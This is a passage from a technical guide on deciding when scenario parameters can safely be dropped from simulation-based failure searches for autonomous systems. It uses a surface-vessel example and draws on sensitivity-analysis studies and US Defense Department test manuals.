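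Software settings also tend to have only a few possible values. A scenario parameter such as sun bearing may have to lie in a narrow band for a failure to occur, so the number of levels can matter more than the strength. If the budget doesn't allow enough of both, the tester can give more levels to the parameters that could plausibly have a narrow dangerous range.

The following table assumes 12 parameters unless it gives another number.

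| Approximate budget | What the tester suspects | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 runs | Failures caused by pairs of conditions | Covering array of strength 2 with 11 levels | Reaches three-way failures only by luck |
| 400 runs | A few parameters with strong effects almost everywhere | Morris screening with 30 trajectories | Usually shows no effect of x9 |
| 1,000 runs, about 100 parameters | A critical range that contains about a tenth of runs | ICSCREAM | Too few examples of rare failures |
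| 1,300 runs | Failures caused by three conditions, each at least a tenth of a range wide | Covering array of strength 3 with 11 levels | Can miss narrower bands |
| 2,000 runs | Several kinds of failure, each in at least 0.2% of scenarios | Random runs, with a separate comparison for each group of failures | Reveals nothing about a kind of failure that has not occurred |
| 14,000 runs | Interactions that affect a few per cent of the variance | Total Sobol indices | Coarse estimates when failures are rare |
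| 15,000 runs | Failures caused by four conditions | Covering array of strength 4 with 11 levels | Can miss narrower bands |
| Several thousand runs | Very rare failures with a margin that falls gradually | Subset simulation, then Shapley effects from the failing runs | Can miss failures without warning |

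## Checking a decision to drop parameters

Screening produces a list of parameters that look safe to drop. The tester can check this list in stages, starting with checks that need few or no new runs. These compare each parameter's sensitivity score with a cutoff, with the score of a dummy parameter, and with the score's sampling error. Later checks need more runs because they compare the full simulation with the simplified one.

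### Cutoffs

*Assessing the predictive impact of factor fixing with an adaptive uncertainty-based approach* (Wang, Guillaume and colleagues, 2022) cites analyses that drop parameters with a total index below 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2. Of these cutoffs, only 0.01 would keep sun bearing (x9) and crossing angle (x3) in the surface vessel example. It is still about five times the 0.0019 that the fixing theorem requires to protect a region the size of B.

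Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, found that a cutoff of 0.01 was too high for a 50-parameter model of a Belgian river basin, because some parameters below it still affected how accurately the model predicted the river's flow.

Morris scores have the units of the output, so no single cutoff suits every simulator. Sarrazin and colleagues divided each parameter's mean absolute effect, μ*, by the largest μ* in the same analysis. On this scale from 0 to 1, cutoffs of 0.026 and 0.027 passed their later checks for two river models, but they say more analysis is needed to know whether similar values work elsewhere. One very strong parameter lowers all the other scores on this scale, so another parameter could fall below the cutoff even if it changes the margin by many metres.

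### Dummy parameters

Comparing a parameter's score with a dummy parameter's accounts for sampling error, which a fixed cutoff does not. Wang and colleagues describe a common rule that treats a parameter as uninfluential if the confidence interval of its score overlaps the dummy's. This rule is risky for a failure search because the intervals are wide when there are few runs. Most then overlap the dummy's, so the tester drops more parameters when there is less evidence.

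The comparison also depends on the choice of score. In *What about totals?*, Plischke and Borgonovo added a dummy input to the Ishigami function, a standard test case with three inputs. The third input affects the output only in combination with the first. One estimate of its first-order index was 0.0001, lower than the dummy's 0.0004. A tester who compared its first-order index with the dummy's would have dropped it, although its total index was about 0.25, meaning that it was involved in about a quarter of the output's variance. They also tried a score that measures how much the whole distribution of the output changes when the input is known. This score clearly separated the third input, at 0.209, from the dummy, at 0.015.

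A dummy parameter is of little use for total indices computed from paired runs, such as Jansen's, because its index is always zero in a deterministic simulator. Any real parameter that changed the output even once has a higher index.

### Bootstrap intervals

Bootstrapping estimates the sampling error of a score without new runs. The tester draws a sample of the same size from the finished runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all, and recomputes the score. The tester repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the resulting scores form a 95 per cent confidence interval. For a Morris analysis the tester resamples whole trajectories, and for a Sobol analysis whole rows with all their swapped copies.

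Suppose three of 1,000 pairs for x9 have different outcomes. The estimated total index is 0.030, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to about 0.07. In a failure search, the tester should drop a parameter only if the upper end of the interval is below the cutoff, so this result is a reason to keep x9.

If none of the pairs changed, no resample can contain a change, so the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero, which looks like perfect certainty. Sarrazin and colleagues warn that bootstrapping can fail when a few input values have a large effect and the sample contains none of them.

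In one study, a screening counted as stable once the intervals for all low-scoring parameters were narrower than 0.05. For the study's two larger river models, Morris screening met this criterion after 560 runs with 13 parameters and 5,100 runs with 50. Estimating total sensitivity indices to the same standard took 262,500 and 208,000 runs. An interval just under 0.05 wide meets the criterion but is still too wide to show that an index is below 0.01.

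### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

Sarrazin and colleagues check the cutoff itself by comparing the outputs of the full and simplified simulations:

1. Run 2,000 random scenarios with all parameters varying.
2. Fix the parameters on the drop list at one set of values, and run 1,600 random scenarios over the rest.
3. Plot the cumulative distribution of the output for both samples, and measure the largest vertical gap between the curves. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
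4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 20 sets of fixed values, and keep the largest gap.
5. Reject the drop list if this gap exceeds a critical value.

The critical value is

c · √[(N₁ + N₂) / (N₁ · N₂)]

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two samples and c depends on the significance level. Sarrazin and colleagues chose a level of 0.001, for which c is about 1.95 and the critical gap about 0.065. They chose such a low level on purpose, so that parameters with a very small influence would still count as uninfluential. One complete test takes 34,000 runs.

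For the model with 50 parameters, the test supported dropping 27 parameters when they were chosen by Morris score, and 21 of those 27 when they were chosen by total index. For the model with 13 parameters, it supported dropping only one.

This test would almost certainly let the tester drop sun bearing (x9). With the failure indicator as output, the gap is the difference between the two failure probabilities. Fixing x9 outside the dazzling band changes the vessel's failure probability by 0.002, and fixing it inside the band changes it by 0.018, both far below 0.065. Using the margin as output instead doesn't help much, because x9 matters in only 2 per cent of scenarios, so the true gap can't exceed 0.02.

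Fixing visibility at a good value removes region A, which contains 96 per cent of the vessel's failures, yet the gap is only 0.05. The test detects the influence of visibility because some of the 20 fixed values will probably be below 0.25, where the gap is 0.15.

The test also doesn't measure which scenarios fail. In the earlier example of wind and current, the vessel still fails half the time when the tester fixes the wind, so the gap is zero even though half of all scenarios now have the wrong outcome.

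An older check, which Sarrazin and colleagues credit to Andres (1997), compares individual scenarios. The tester plots each output of the full simulation against the output of the same scenario with the dropped parameters fixed. If those parameters have no effect, every point lies on the line where the two outputs are equal. Later users summarised the plot with a correlation coefficient, which can't detect a constant shift. If fixing the dropped parameters adds 20 metres to every margin, the correlation is still 1, but every run that failed by less than 20 metres now passes.

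### The paired test

A paired test counts the scenarios in which the dropped parameters change the outcome:

1. Draw a random scenario and simulate it.
2. Keep the retained parameters, redraw all the dropped ones together, and simulate again with the same seed.
3. Count the pairs in which one run fails and the other does not.

Redrawing the dropped parameters together also tests interactions among them. Each pair of scenarios takes two runs, however many parameters the tester drops. If dropped parameters depend on retained ones, the tester needs to draw them conditionally on the retained values, as in a Sobol analysis.

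Let q be the true share of pairs in which the outcome changes. The chance that n independent pairs show no change is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This share q is also the average volume mapped wrongly if the tester later fixes the dropped parameters at random values. The last column of the table covers the case where the tester drops all the vessel's parameters except closing speed and visibility.

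| Pairs without a change | Runs | Upper bound on q | Bound compared with the volume of region B | Chance of seeing no change for the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.03 | 15 times | 67% |
| 300 | 600 | 0.01 | 5 times | 30% |
| 750 | 1,500 | 0.004 | 2 times | 5% |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 0.002 | Equal | 0.3% |

A check with 300 pairs only bounds the wrongly mapped volume at 0.01, and it has a 30 per cent chance of missing region B. The tester needs 1,500 pairs to lower the bound to 0.002.

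The test detects region B sooner than the bound suggests because either run of a pair can land in the region, which makes the share of pairs that change almost twice the region's volume. But 750 pairs take 1,500 runs, about as many as plain random sampling needs to hit region B with the same 95 per cent probability. The test is still worthwhile because its runs, all random scenarios over the full parameter space, also count as exploration.

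One pair of runs with different results is enough reason to revise the drop list. If the two runs differ in ten parameters, the tester can find one that matters in at most four more runs by halving. The tester gives half of the ten their values from the other run, simulates again, and continues with whichever half contains the change. The tester then returns the parameter found this way to the search and tests the shortened drop list with new pairs.

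Old pairs are unsuitable for the new test because the tester used them to choose the list. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If a tester tries five lists and each changes the outcome in 0.2 per cent of pairs, there is about a 22 per cent chance that at least one passes a test with 1,500 pairs.

### Pairs near a known border

Most random pairs are far from any border, so placing pairs near a known border is a more efficient way to check whether the dropped parameters move it. Suppose that heavy rain, which occurs in half of all scenarios, lowers the closing speed at which the vessel fails in poor visibility from 0.80 to 0.78. If rain is on the drop list, a random pair has only a 0.25 per cent chance of revealing this, and the tester needs about 1,200 pairs for a 95 per cent chance. If the pairs are restricted to visibility below 0.25 and closing speed between 0.77 and 0.81, a quarter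 of them reveal it, so 11 pairs are enough for the same 95 per cent chance.

Border pairs cannot reveal region B, however many the tester runs, because they all have closing speeds near 0.8 and region B lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The tester should therefore count them separately from the random pairs. Adding 1,000 border pairs to 500 random ones does not lower the bound to 0.002, because only the random pairs are evidence about the whole parameter space.

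### Fixing a parameter or drawing it at random

A tester who drops a parameter still has to choose how to set it during the search. Wang and colleagues list three common practices: using the simulator's nominal value, using the average of the parameter's distribution, or drawing a value at random. Fixing sun bearing at its average, 0.5, would hide region B.

The following table compares the options for x9. Except where a row describes random exploration, the tester maps failures over closing speed, visibility and crossing angle using a grid with ten levels of each, which takes 1,000 runs.

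| Treatment of x9 | Chance of reaching region B | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix it at 0.5 | None | 1,000 |
| Explore with random values of all parameters | 0.002 per run | 1,497 for a 95% chance |
| Repeat the grid at random fixed values of x9 | 10% per repeat | 29,000 for a 95% chance (29 repeats) |
| Repeat the grid at ten evenly spaced values of x9 | Certain for a band one tenth wide | 10,000 |

Repeating the search at different values of x9 saves no runs here. Ten repeats at evenly spaced values are the same as a grid that includes x9, and 29 repeats at random values take almost three times as many runs and give a less certain result.

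Drawing x9 at random means the search can still find failures in region B, but it makes the outcomes noisy. When closing speed and crossing angle are both in their bands for region B, the vessel fails one time in ten, depending on the value of x9, which the search ignores. A single run there will usually succeed, and it takes 29 runs with the retained parameters at the same values to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

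In boundary mapping, neighbouring runs in this part of the parameter space will keep ending differently from each other, however many runs the program adds. RAPT's nearest-neighbour method may therefore use many runs searching for a boundary that doesn't exist in the retained parameters.

A tester who draws a dropped parameter at random should still save its value from each run. If several unexplained failures all have a sun bearing between 0.1 and 0.2, the saved values will show it. If the tester fixes the sun bearing instead, every run has the same value, so the results can't show such a pattern.

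Wang and colleagues also suggest judging a reduction at the fixed values that cause the largest error, so that the error isn't underestimated. For x9 these values are inside the dazzling band, where the simplified simulation exaggerates region B instead of hiding it. But the tester would have to know the dangerous values in advance, and another failure region might occur only with the sun in a different position.

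### Exploring with all parameters and mapping with a few

A good compromise is to keep all parameters while looking for failures and to drop some only while mapping the border of one region:

1. Explore with random scenarios in which all 12 parameters vary, until some runs fail.
2. Start from a failing run and redraw each parameter in turn to find out which ones can end the failure.
3. Hold the other parameters at their values from the failing run, and map the border over those that matter.
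4. Check the mapped border with pairs on both sides of it, redrawing all the parameters held fixed in step 3.
5. Return to exploring with all 12 parameters.

The fixed values in step 3 can't make the search miss the region, because they come from a failing run inside it. The list of parameters can also be shorter than one that has to work for the whole space. Visibility has the second-highest total index for the vessel but no effect on region B, so the tester can drop it while mapping that region. The tester can also drop crossing angle and sun bearing while mapping region A.

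With ten levels per parameter, a grid takes 100 runs in region A and 1,000 in region B. Exploration adds 1,500 runs and the redraws add 36 per region, for a total of about 2,700. A grid over all four relevant parameters would take 10,000.

The main weakness is that a parameter may have no effect near the first failing run but still move the border elsewhere, so the tester should repeat the redraws at several failing runs far apart. The pairs in step 4 help for the same reason.

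### Studies that compared results before and after

Wang and colleagues directly measured the error from dropping inputs. They used a 21-input version of the g-function, the test case from the fixing theorem. After ranking the inputs, they grouped those whose ranks they could not reliably distinguish. They then fixed the weakest group, then the next weakest, and each time compared the outputs with those of the full function. Their main error measure was the average absolute difference between the two outputs, divided by the average output.

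Morris screening took 1,760 runs and the Sobol analysis took 18,400, yet both identified the same nine inputs as safe to fix. This supports using Morris screening when the inputs affect the output across most of their range, as they do in the g-function, which has nothing like region B.

The usual cutoff, which drops every input with a total index below 0.01, would have fixed ten inputs and caused an error of 7.7 per cent, above the chosen limit of 6 per cent. Wang and colleagues had started with a limit of 5 per cent and raised it when fixing nine inputs gave an error between about 4.5 and 6 per cent. They present this as a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and computing time, but a limit changed after the results are known offers much less protection in a safety test.

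As in the earlier test of the g-function, the error depended on the fixed value. Fixing the six weakest inputs at 0.25 caused an error of less than 2 per cent, but fixing them at 0 or 0.5 caused an error of up to 7.4 per cent. The error also depended on how it was measured. Fixing 12 inputs reduced the correlation with the full function by less than 6 per cent but caused an average absolute error of nearly 20 per cent.

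A smaller example from Wang and colleagues shows how this can affect failures. The output is (0.5·x1 + x2)², with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. Fixing x1 at 0.5 lowers the average output only from 0.67 to 0.64, but the output then cannot go below 0.0625. If this were a safety score and anything below 0.05 counted as a failure, 5 per cent of scenarios would fail when both inputs vary and none would fail with x1 fixed. Wang and colleagues recommend measures such as the probability of failure when extreme outcomes matter.

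Research on automated driving has produced more favourable results. In *Feature Reduction for Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Lankhorst (2025) compared ten ways of reducing the number of scenario parameters. Some select a subset, and others combine the parameters into fewer new ones. The data came from earlier simulations of driver models in three types of traffic scenario based on real-world data. Lankhorst trained two machine-learning classifiers to predict failures from the parameters, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, performed better. The estimates of failure stayed reliable with a small fraction of the original parameters.

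The thesis describes some estimates as marginally better after the reduction. The journal version, *Feature Reduction for Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Lankhorst, de Gelder and colleagues, 2026), calls them significantly better. An improvement is plausible because a classifier can fit chance patterns in irrelevant parameters.

These comparisons test how well a classifier predicts failures, but a classifier may miss the rare ones even with all the parameters. *High-Dimensional Fault Tolerance Testing of Highly Automated Vehicles Based on Low-Rank Models* (2024) reports that XGBoost had an F1 score of zero on simulated faults in a cut-in scenario, where 9 per cent of the possible faults were critical. Five other methods all found some of the critical faults. If a classifier misses a type of failure with all the parameters, dropping some of them can't make its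 predictions for that type noticeably worse.

The measure of success can also hide what is lost by dropping a parameter. Lankhorst chose the best reduced set by the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the classifier's threshold for predicting failure is lowered. A perfect classifier has an area of 1. For the surface vessel, the best possible classifier without sun bearing would still have an area above 0.99, because region B contains so few of the failures. A tester who saw this figure would probably conclude that x9 was safe to drop.

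De Gelder and Op den Camp avoided the first of these problems in their earlier study of traffic parameters by simulating the simplified scenarios again. This takes more computing time, but it shows what the system under test does when a parameter is dropped from the scenario.

In *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025), Grosse, Nickovic and colleagues studied how screening parameters affects the search itself. They used sensitivity analysis to help testers choose which parameters to vary, then tried three search methods in a simulated highway scenario. The methods differed in how strongly they focused on the most promising scenarios found so far.

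Reducing the uncertainty from the parameters helped some of the methods find critical scenarios, while the input parameter values stayed diverse. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the search method, and a tester can't assume that fewer parameters will always help. A search can also find more critical scenarios by finding the same kind of failure more often. If the vessel's tester fixed x9 at 0.5 and then found twice as many failures, all of them would be in region A.

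## When a completeness claim may cover dropped parameters

When a tester fixes sun bearing (x9) at 0.5 and searches the surface vessel's other 11 parameters, the search covers only part of the original 12-parameter space. The tester's reason for dropping x9 determines whether a completeness claim may still apply to all 12 parameters.

| Ground for dropping | What the tester must show | What the claim may cover |
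|---|---|---|
| No use | Neither the system nor the simulator uses the parameter | The full parameter space |
| Redundancy | Symmetry or dimensional analysis gives the same outcomes from fewer quantities | The full parameter space |
| Monotone margin | Moving the parameter in one direction never raises the margin | The full space, if the tester fixes the parameter at its worst end |
| Bounded effect | The parameter never changes the margin by more than B | The full space, if the search maps all margins below B |
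| Low estimated index | Changing the parameter rarely or never mattered in random runs | The volume of wrongly mapped scenarios, under a stated distribution |
| Expert judgement | A specialist considers the parameter irrelevant | Only scenarios with the parameter at its fixed value |

### Parameters that the system does not use

The simplest way to prove that a dropped parameter cannot change the outcome is to trace its value through the code after the scenario file sets it. The proof holds if the value never reaches a calculation that affects the vessel, its sensors or the other traffic. Each failure region then keeps its volume in the reduced space, so the completeness claim carries over with the same stated size.

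Suppose the simulator stores a hull colour for each ship, which only the graphics display uses, and the vessel detects traffic by radar alone. The tester can then leave out hull colour. The proof that hull colour is irrelevant fails if the simulator also uses it somewhere less obvious. For example, if the vessel also has a camera, and the simulator creates the camera's images with the same graphics software, hull colour affects how early the vessel detects another ship.

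A proof about the simulator applies only to the simulated vessel. If the simulator does not model glare, a search at one sun bearing covers all sun bearings in simulation. To extend that claim to the real vessel, the tester must also show that sunlight cannot affect it, for example because it has no camera or other optical sensor.

### Symmetry and dimensional analysis

A parameter can affect the outcome and still be redundant. On open water without wind, current or sun, rotating the whole scenario by any angle doesn't change the outcome. The compass headings of two ships then matter only through the difference between them, so the tester can replace two parameters with one. If both headings are uniform over the full circle, the difference is too, and each failure region keeps its volume. If each heading covers only a quarter of the circle, small differences are more common than large ones,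 and the tester has to allow for this when calculating volumes.

Anything with a fixed compass direction breaks rotational symmetry. With the sun in the south-west, rotating the whole encounter changes which ship faces the glare. Mirror symmetry is even less reliable, because the international collision rules treat port and starboard differently. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way. Even where the physics and the rules are symmetric, a neural network trained to steer from examples may steer differently in a scene and its mirror image. The tester therefore has to prove the symmetry for the software as well.

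Dimensional analysis uses the fact that physical laws do not depend on the choice of units. By a result known as the Buckingham π theorem, a relation among n physical quantities that involve k independent units reduces to a relation among n − k numbers without units. Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v from a distance g. It starts to brake after a reaction time t and then slows down at a constant rate a. It hits the obstacle if

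v·t + v²/(2a) > g

Dividing both sides by v²/a gives

a·t/v + 1/2 > a·g/v²

The four parameters involve two units, metres and seconds, so the two numbers a·t/v and a·g/v² are enough. With ten values of each, the grid shrinks from 10,000 runs to 100. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (v) that reacts in 1 second (t) and brakes at 5 metres per second squared (a) needs 60 metres to stop. A car with the same brakes travelling at 10 metres per second that reacts in half a second needs 15 metres. If the obstacles are at those distances (g), the two numbers are 0.25 and 0.75 for both cars, so a single run covers both.

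This reasoning fails if the tester has overlooked a fixed length, time or speed in the system. Suppose the sensor detects obstacles only within 50 metres. The first car detects its obstacle 10 metres too late and hits it, while the second still stops in time. The sensor range s is a fifth quantity and adds a third number, a·s/v². Autonomous systems contain many constants of this kind, such as the interval between camera images or a required clearance of 100 metres.

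The new numbers are usually not uniformly distributed, even if the original parameters are. To state a region's volume as a share of the original space, the tester has to sample the original parameters and count how many of the resulting scenarios fall in the region.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), on validating simulations for operational and live-fire testing, sometimes allows testers to use physical law to extend live results to conditions without live data. They must understand the simulation's limitations and quantify the uncertainty.

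### Monotone margins

The margin is monotone in a parameter if moving the parameter in one direction never raises the margin, whatever the values of the other parameters. The tester can then fix the parameter at its worst end, because a scenario that succeeds there succeeds at every other value of the parameter. Any failure region in the full space therefore appears in the reduced one, with a volume at least as large. Separate regions stay separate because each extends to the worst end in the full space.

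To find failures, the tester only needs this to hold for the failure indicator, as it does for visibility (x2) in the surface vessel example. Region A requires visibility below 0.25 and region B does not depend on it, so better visibility never causes a failure. A tester who proved this could fix visibility at 0 and still find both regions. Region A would fill 20 per cent of the reduced space instead of 5 per cent of the full one, which makes it easier to find but exaggerates how often the vessel fails.

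Fixing closing speed (x1) at 1 would hide region B, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5, even though closing speed seems an equally good candidate because a faster approach leaves less time to react. Visibility could cause the same problem in a vessel that adapts to it. If the software slows the vessel once visibility falls below a threshold, a light haze may be more dangerous than thick fog.

Some parameters have no single worst end. In the earlier example, a vessel drifts into danger when wind and current push it the same way, so the dangerous wind direction depends on the current. The tester can fix several monotone parameters together only if the worst end of each is the same for all values of the others.

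In a deterministic simulator, one elementary effect with the wrong sign is enough to disprove monotonicity. If all the effects have the same sign, the mean absolute value μ* equals the size of the mean μ, but this does not prove monotonicity because the margin may still dip between the tested points. A proof has to come from the equations or the code. For the braking car, the stopping distance v·t + v²/(2a) always grows with the reaction time t, so the tester can fix t at its longest value.

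### Bounded effects

A tester can also drop parameters that do affect the margin, as long as there is a proven limit to how much. Let y stand for the retained parameters and z for the dropped ones, which the tester fixes at z₀. Suppose that

|f(y, z) − f(y, z₀)| ≤ B for all y and z

The search then has to map every scenario in which the simplified simulation gives a margin below B, instead of below 0. The proof takes two lines:

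1. If a scenario fails in the full simulation, f(y, z) < 0.
2. Then f(y, z₀) ≤ f(y, z) + B < B, so the map includes it.

The system succeeds for every value of the dropped parameters where the simplified margin is B or more, and fails for every value where the margin is below −B. In between, the outcome may depend on the dropped parameters, so the tester has to vary them in further runs. Two separate failure regions can also lie within one mapped region, so the tester should do these runs before counting regions.

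Suppose the simulator calculates the vessel's track and then adds a sideways sway of up to 5 metres that doesn't affect the sensors or the steering. Changing the timing of the waves moves the vessel by at most 10 metres at any moment, so the margin, meaning the shortest distance to other traffic, also changes by at most 10 metres. The tester can fix the timing and map all margins below 10 metres. This would not work if the sway also moved the camera, because the vessel might then detect another ship slightly later and turn to port instead of starboard, which could change the margin by hundreds of metres.

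If the margin is smooth, the limit can come from its slope. If the slope in the direction of a parameter never exceeds C in size, fixing that parameter at 0.5 changes the margin by at most C/2, because no value is more than half the range away. Kucherenko and Iooss show that the same condition limits the total index:

T ≤ C² / (12V)

The squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, and half of that is the factor of 1/12. The earlier bound based on the mean squared slope limits only the index. It gives no value for B, because a very steep slope in a tiny region barely changes the mean.

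The total index and the largest change can lead to opposite decisions. The table below assumes the margin has a standard deviation of 100 metres.

| Dropped parameter | Largest change in margin | Total index for the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the margin steadily by 40 m over its range, fixed at 0.5 | 20 m | 0.013 |
| Sun bearing, which lowers the margin by 200 m in region B only, fixed at 0.5 | 200 m | 0.007 |

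A tester with a cutoff of 0.01 would keep the first parameter and drop sun bearing. But the first parameter is safe to drop if the tester maps every scenario with a margin below 20 metres. To drop sun bearing safely, the tester would have to map every scenario with a margin below 200 metres, which could be most of the parameter space.

When several parameters are dropped, the limits on how much each can change the margin add up, provided that each limit holds for all values of the others. Ten dropped parameters with a limit of 20 metres each would require a map of all margins below 200 metres. Each limit must be proven, because the largest change in 1,000 sampled pairs may be far smaller than the largest change overall.

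### Low scores and expert judgement

A low estimated sensitivity index is evidence about an average over many scenarios, whereas the four grounds above apply to each scenario. The true index limits the wrongly mapped volume through the fixing theorem, and a paired test that shows no changes limits it directly. Both limits hold only for the scenario distribution used, so the tester has to state that distribution along with the volume and the confidence level.

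Both limits also assume that the tester draws the fixed value at random. A tester who has already chosen 0.5 for x9 can adapt the paired test by simulating each random scenario twice, once as drawn and once with x9 set to 0.5. The share of pairs with different outcomes then estimates the wrongly mapped volume for that value.

Barbedienne and colleagues warn that if screening wrongly classifies an influential parameter as negligible, the error carries over into all later analyses. In a failure search, it also carries over into the completeness claim.

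Expert judgement supports a weaker completeness claim than a measured sensitivity score does. If a specialist calls the sun's bearing irrelevant, the tester has a reason to vary other parameters first, but no evidence about the bearings that nobody tried. The claim can then cover only the slice of the parameter space that the tester searched.

The specialist's reason for dropping a parameter can sometimes lead to a proof. For example, the tester can check that the vessel has no optical sensors, and this may show that sunlight has no effect. A report that glare has never caused a problem is much weaker evidence, because the vessel may have sailed only on routes where the dangerous crossing angle is rare.

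### Three claims for the surface vessel

Suppose the tester drops x9 because of its low score, fixes it at 0.5 and simulates 4,601 random scenarios over the other 11 parameters. The tester also runs the adapted paired test with 300 pairs, and no outcome changes. For this vessel, the paired test has a 55 per cent chance of finding no change even though region B exists.

The tester might then write a claim about all 12 parameters:

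> The search has found every failure region with a volume of 0.002 or more in the 12-parameter space.

This claim is unjustified and also false, because no run with x9 at 0.5 can reach region B.

A claim limited to x9 = 0.5 is correct:

> With sun bearing fixed at 0.5, the search found at least one failure in every failure region that fills at least 0.2 per cent of the space of the other 11 parameters (95 per cent confidence). The search did not cover other sun bearings.

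The last sentence matters because a reader who sees only "11 parameters" may not realise that there was a twelfth.

The paired test supports a statistical claim about the other sun bearings:

> If all 12 parameters are independent and uniform, fixing sun bearing at 0.5 gives the wrong outcome in at most 1 per cent of scenarios (95 per cent confidence, based on 300 random pairs in which the outcome never changed).

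This is also correct, but the permitted error is five times the volume of region B. A failure region that fills more than 1 per cent of the full space cannot have disappeared completely, but a smaller one could have. The tester can publish the second and third claims together, with at least 90 per cent confidence that both are true.

Fixing x9 saved no runs in this random search. If the tester had also varied x9, the same 4,601 runs would have supported a claim about all 12 parameters.

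### Opponents who choose the conditions

The statistical claim assumes that sun bearing varies by chance. An opponent who wants the vessel to fail can choose the bearing, for example by approaching from the direction of the sun.

| What the opponent controls | Share of scenarios in region B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2% |
| Sun bearing | 2% |
| Sun bearing and crossing angle | 20% |
| Sun bearing, crossing angle and closing speed | 100% |

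The wrongly mapped volume under the tester's distribution is the same in every row, but the opponent makes the wrongly mapped scenarios happen more often. An opponent who controls all three parameters can cause a failure every time, however small the region is. A smaller region is only harder to find. An opponent with a copy of the simulator and the vessel's software could probably find region B in about 1,500 random runs.

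The four grounds that rest on proof also hold against an opponent, because they cover every scenario within the stated ranges. But an opponent may go outside those ranges or introduce a condition the tester never listed. For instance, an opponent might dazzle the camera with a searchlight, whatever the sun's bearing.

In its manual on simulation, the Department of Defense requires its organisations to protect validation reports that reveal weaknesses an adversary could exploit. A list of dropped parameters and their fixed values may need the same protection, because it would show an adversary which conditions the tester did not search.

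### Updates and retraining

A proof or a score applies only to the version the tester examined. If an update adds a camera, sunlight may start to affect a vessel that previously relied on radar. A new cautious mode can make thick fog safer than haze, so the margin is no longer monotone in visibility. A new rule for choosing which way to turn can make a small bounded effect much larger.

Even an update that only improves the system can make old scores misleading. Suppose retraining removes region A and leaves region B unchanged. Sun bearing's total index for the failure indicator then rises from 0.037 to 0.90, as it did when good visibility ruled out region A. A tester who kept the old scores would drop sun bearing, even though it is now one of the most influential parameters.

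Retraining on the same data can also produce a different model. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, tells testers to allow for this. Test plans must explain when and how often developers train the models and which tests are needed during training. Each programme also needs a plan for noticing changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing.

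Other rules link testing to changes in the system. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), programmes update their test strategy after major changes, such as new capabilities. Barbedienne and colleagues describe a similar principle in NASA's standard for models and simulations, whose requirements engineers must review at every modification. They also argue that an analysis of influence must use the scenarios and parameter ranges that the decision depends on, so a change in the vessel's mission is another reason to repeat the screening.

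Some systems keep learning in service, so they can change without an official update. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), such a system may forget its training for rare but important situations if everyday use does not include them. A vessel that seldom meets a ship crossing in low sun could develop a failure like region B in this way.

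The tester can start the new screening with another paired test, since 300 pairs take only 600 runs. If the developers have seen the old pairs, they may have tuned the system to them, so the tester should draw new ones. The Department of Defense similarly requires a separate test dataset that testers do not share with developers. A new version of the simulator also requires a new screening. If that version adds glare, for example, sun bearing may become influential even though the vessel's software is unchanged.

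### US policy on omitted conditions

The simulation manual and the manual on autonomous systems both took effect in December 2024, but the simulation manual has the more direct rule on omitted conditions. In it, the Department of Defense requires validation plans to list the factors that testers will vary and to describe any missing parameters or unvaried conditions that may significantly influence the results. The Department's reason is that a simulation may be valid under some conditions and not others. Officials may accredit a simulation (approve it for a particular use) only for the operating conditions in which testers have validated it.

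A claim limited to x9 = 0.5 follows the same principle, because it covers only the conditions the tester examined. But the manual contains no test for when a tester may drop a parameter, and no cutoff for a sensitivity score. The duty to describe an omitted condition also depends on someone recognising that it may be influential. A tester who trusts sun bearing's low score could conclude that the plan need not mention it.

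When live data for a quantitative comparison are missing, the manual lists sensitivity analysis and expert review among the other ways to find out what, if anything, the simulation can show. The results still need a discussion of their limitations, and the lack of live data may prevent accreditation for those conditions.

The manual on autonomous systems does not mention screening or dropping parameters, but the Department of Defense requires testers to define the operational space and develop a rationale for the system's performance across all of it. A low sensitivity score alone would be a weak rationale for the parameter values that a search left out. To judge whether the data are sufficient, the manual suggests comparing the interactions between features in a dataset with those in the operational environment. It also names combinatorial testing, the approach behind covering arrays, as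 an example of a suitable advanced method.

This manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, so it would not cover a vessel that learned to steer that way. The Department plans to add both when test procedures for them mature.

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense lists sun angles and visibility among the weather factors that can affect an autonomous system, and estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily number in the billions or trillions. It recommends statistical design of experiments to identify the most critical factors and interactions with as few tests as possible. The guidebook's eight steps for test planning include listing all relevant inputs and building a test matrix, but none specifies what a tester must show before leaving out a listed input.

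For simulations with many dimensions, the guidebook suggests dividing up the space, taking larger samples or using principal component analysis, which replaces correlated quantities with fewer combined ones. Principal component analysis would give no reason to drop any of the surface vessel's 12 parameters, because they are independent and equally spread. It also does not use the outcomes of the runs, so it cannot show which parameters cause failures.

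A tester can go further than these documents require by recording why each parameter was dropped, its fixed value or distribution, and the versions of the system and simulator. For sun bearing, the record would show that it was dropped because of a low score and fixed at 0.5. A reviewer could then see that the search does not support a completeness claim for other sun bearings.
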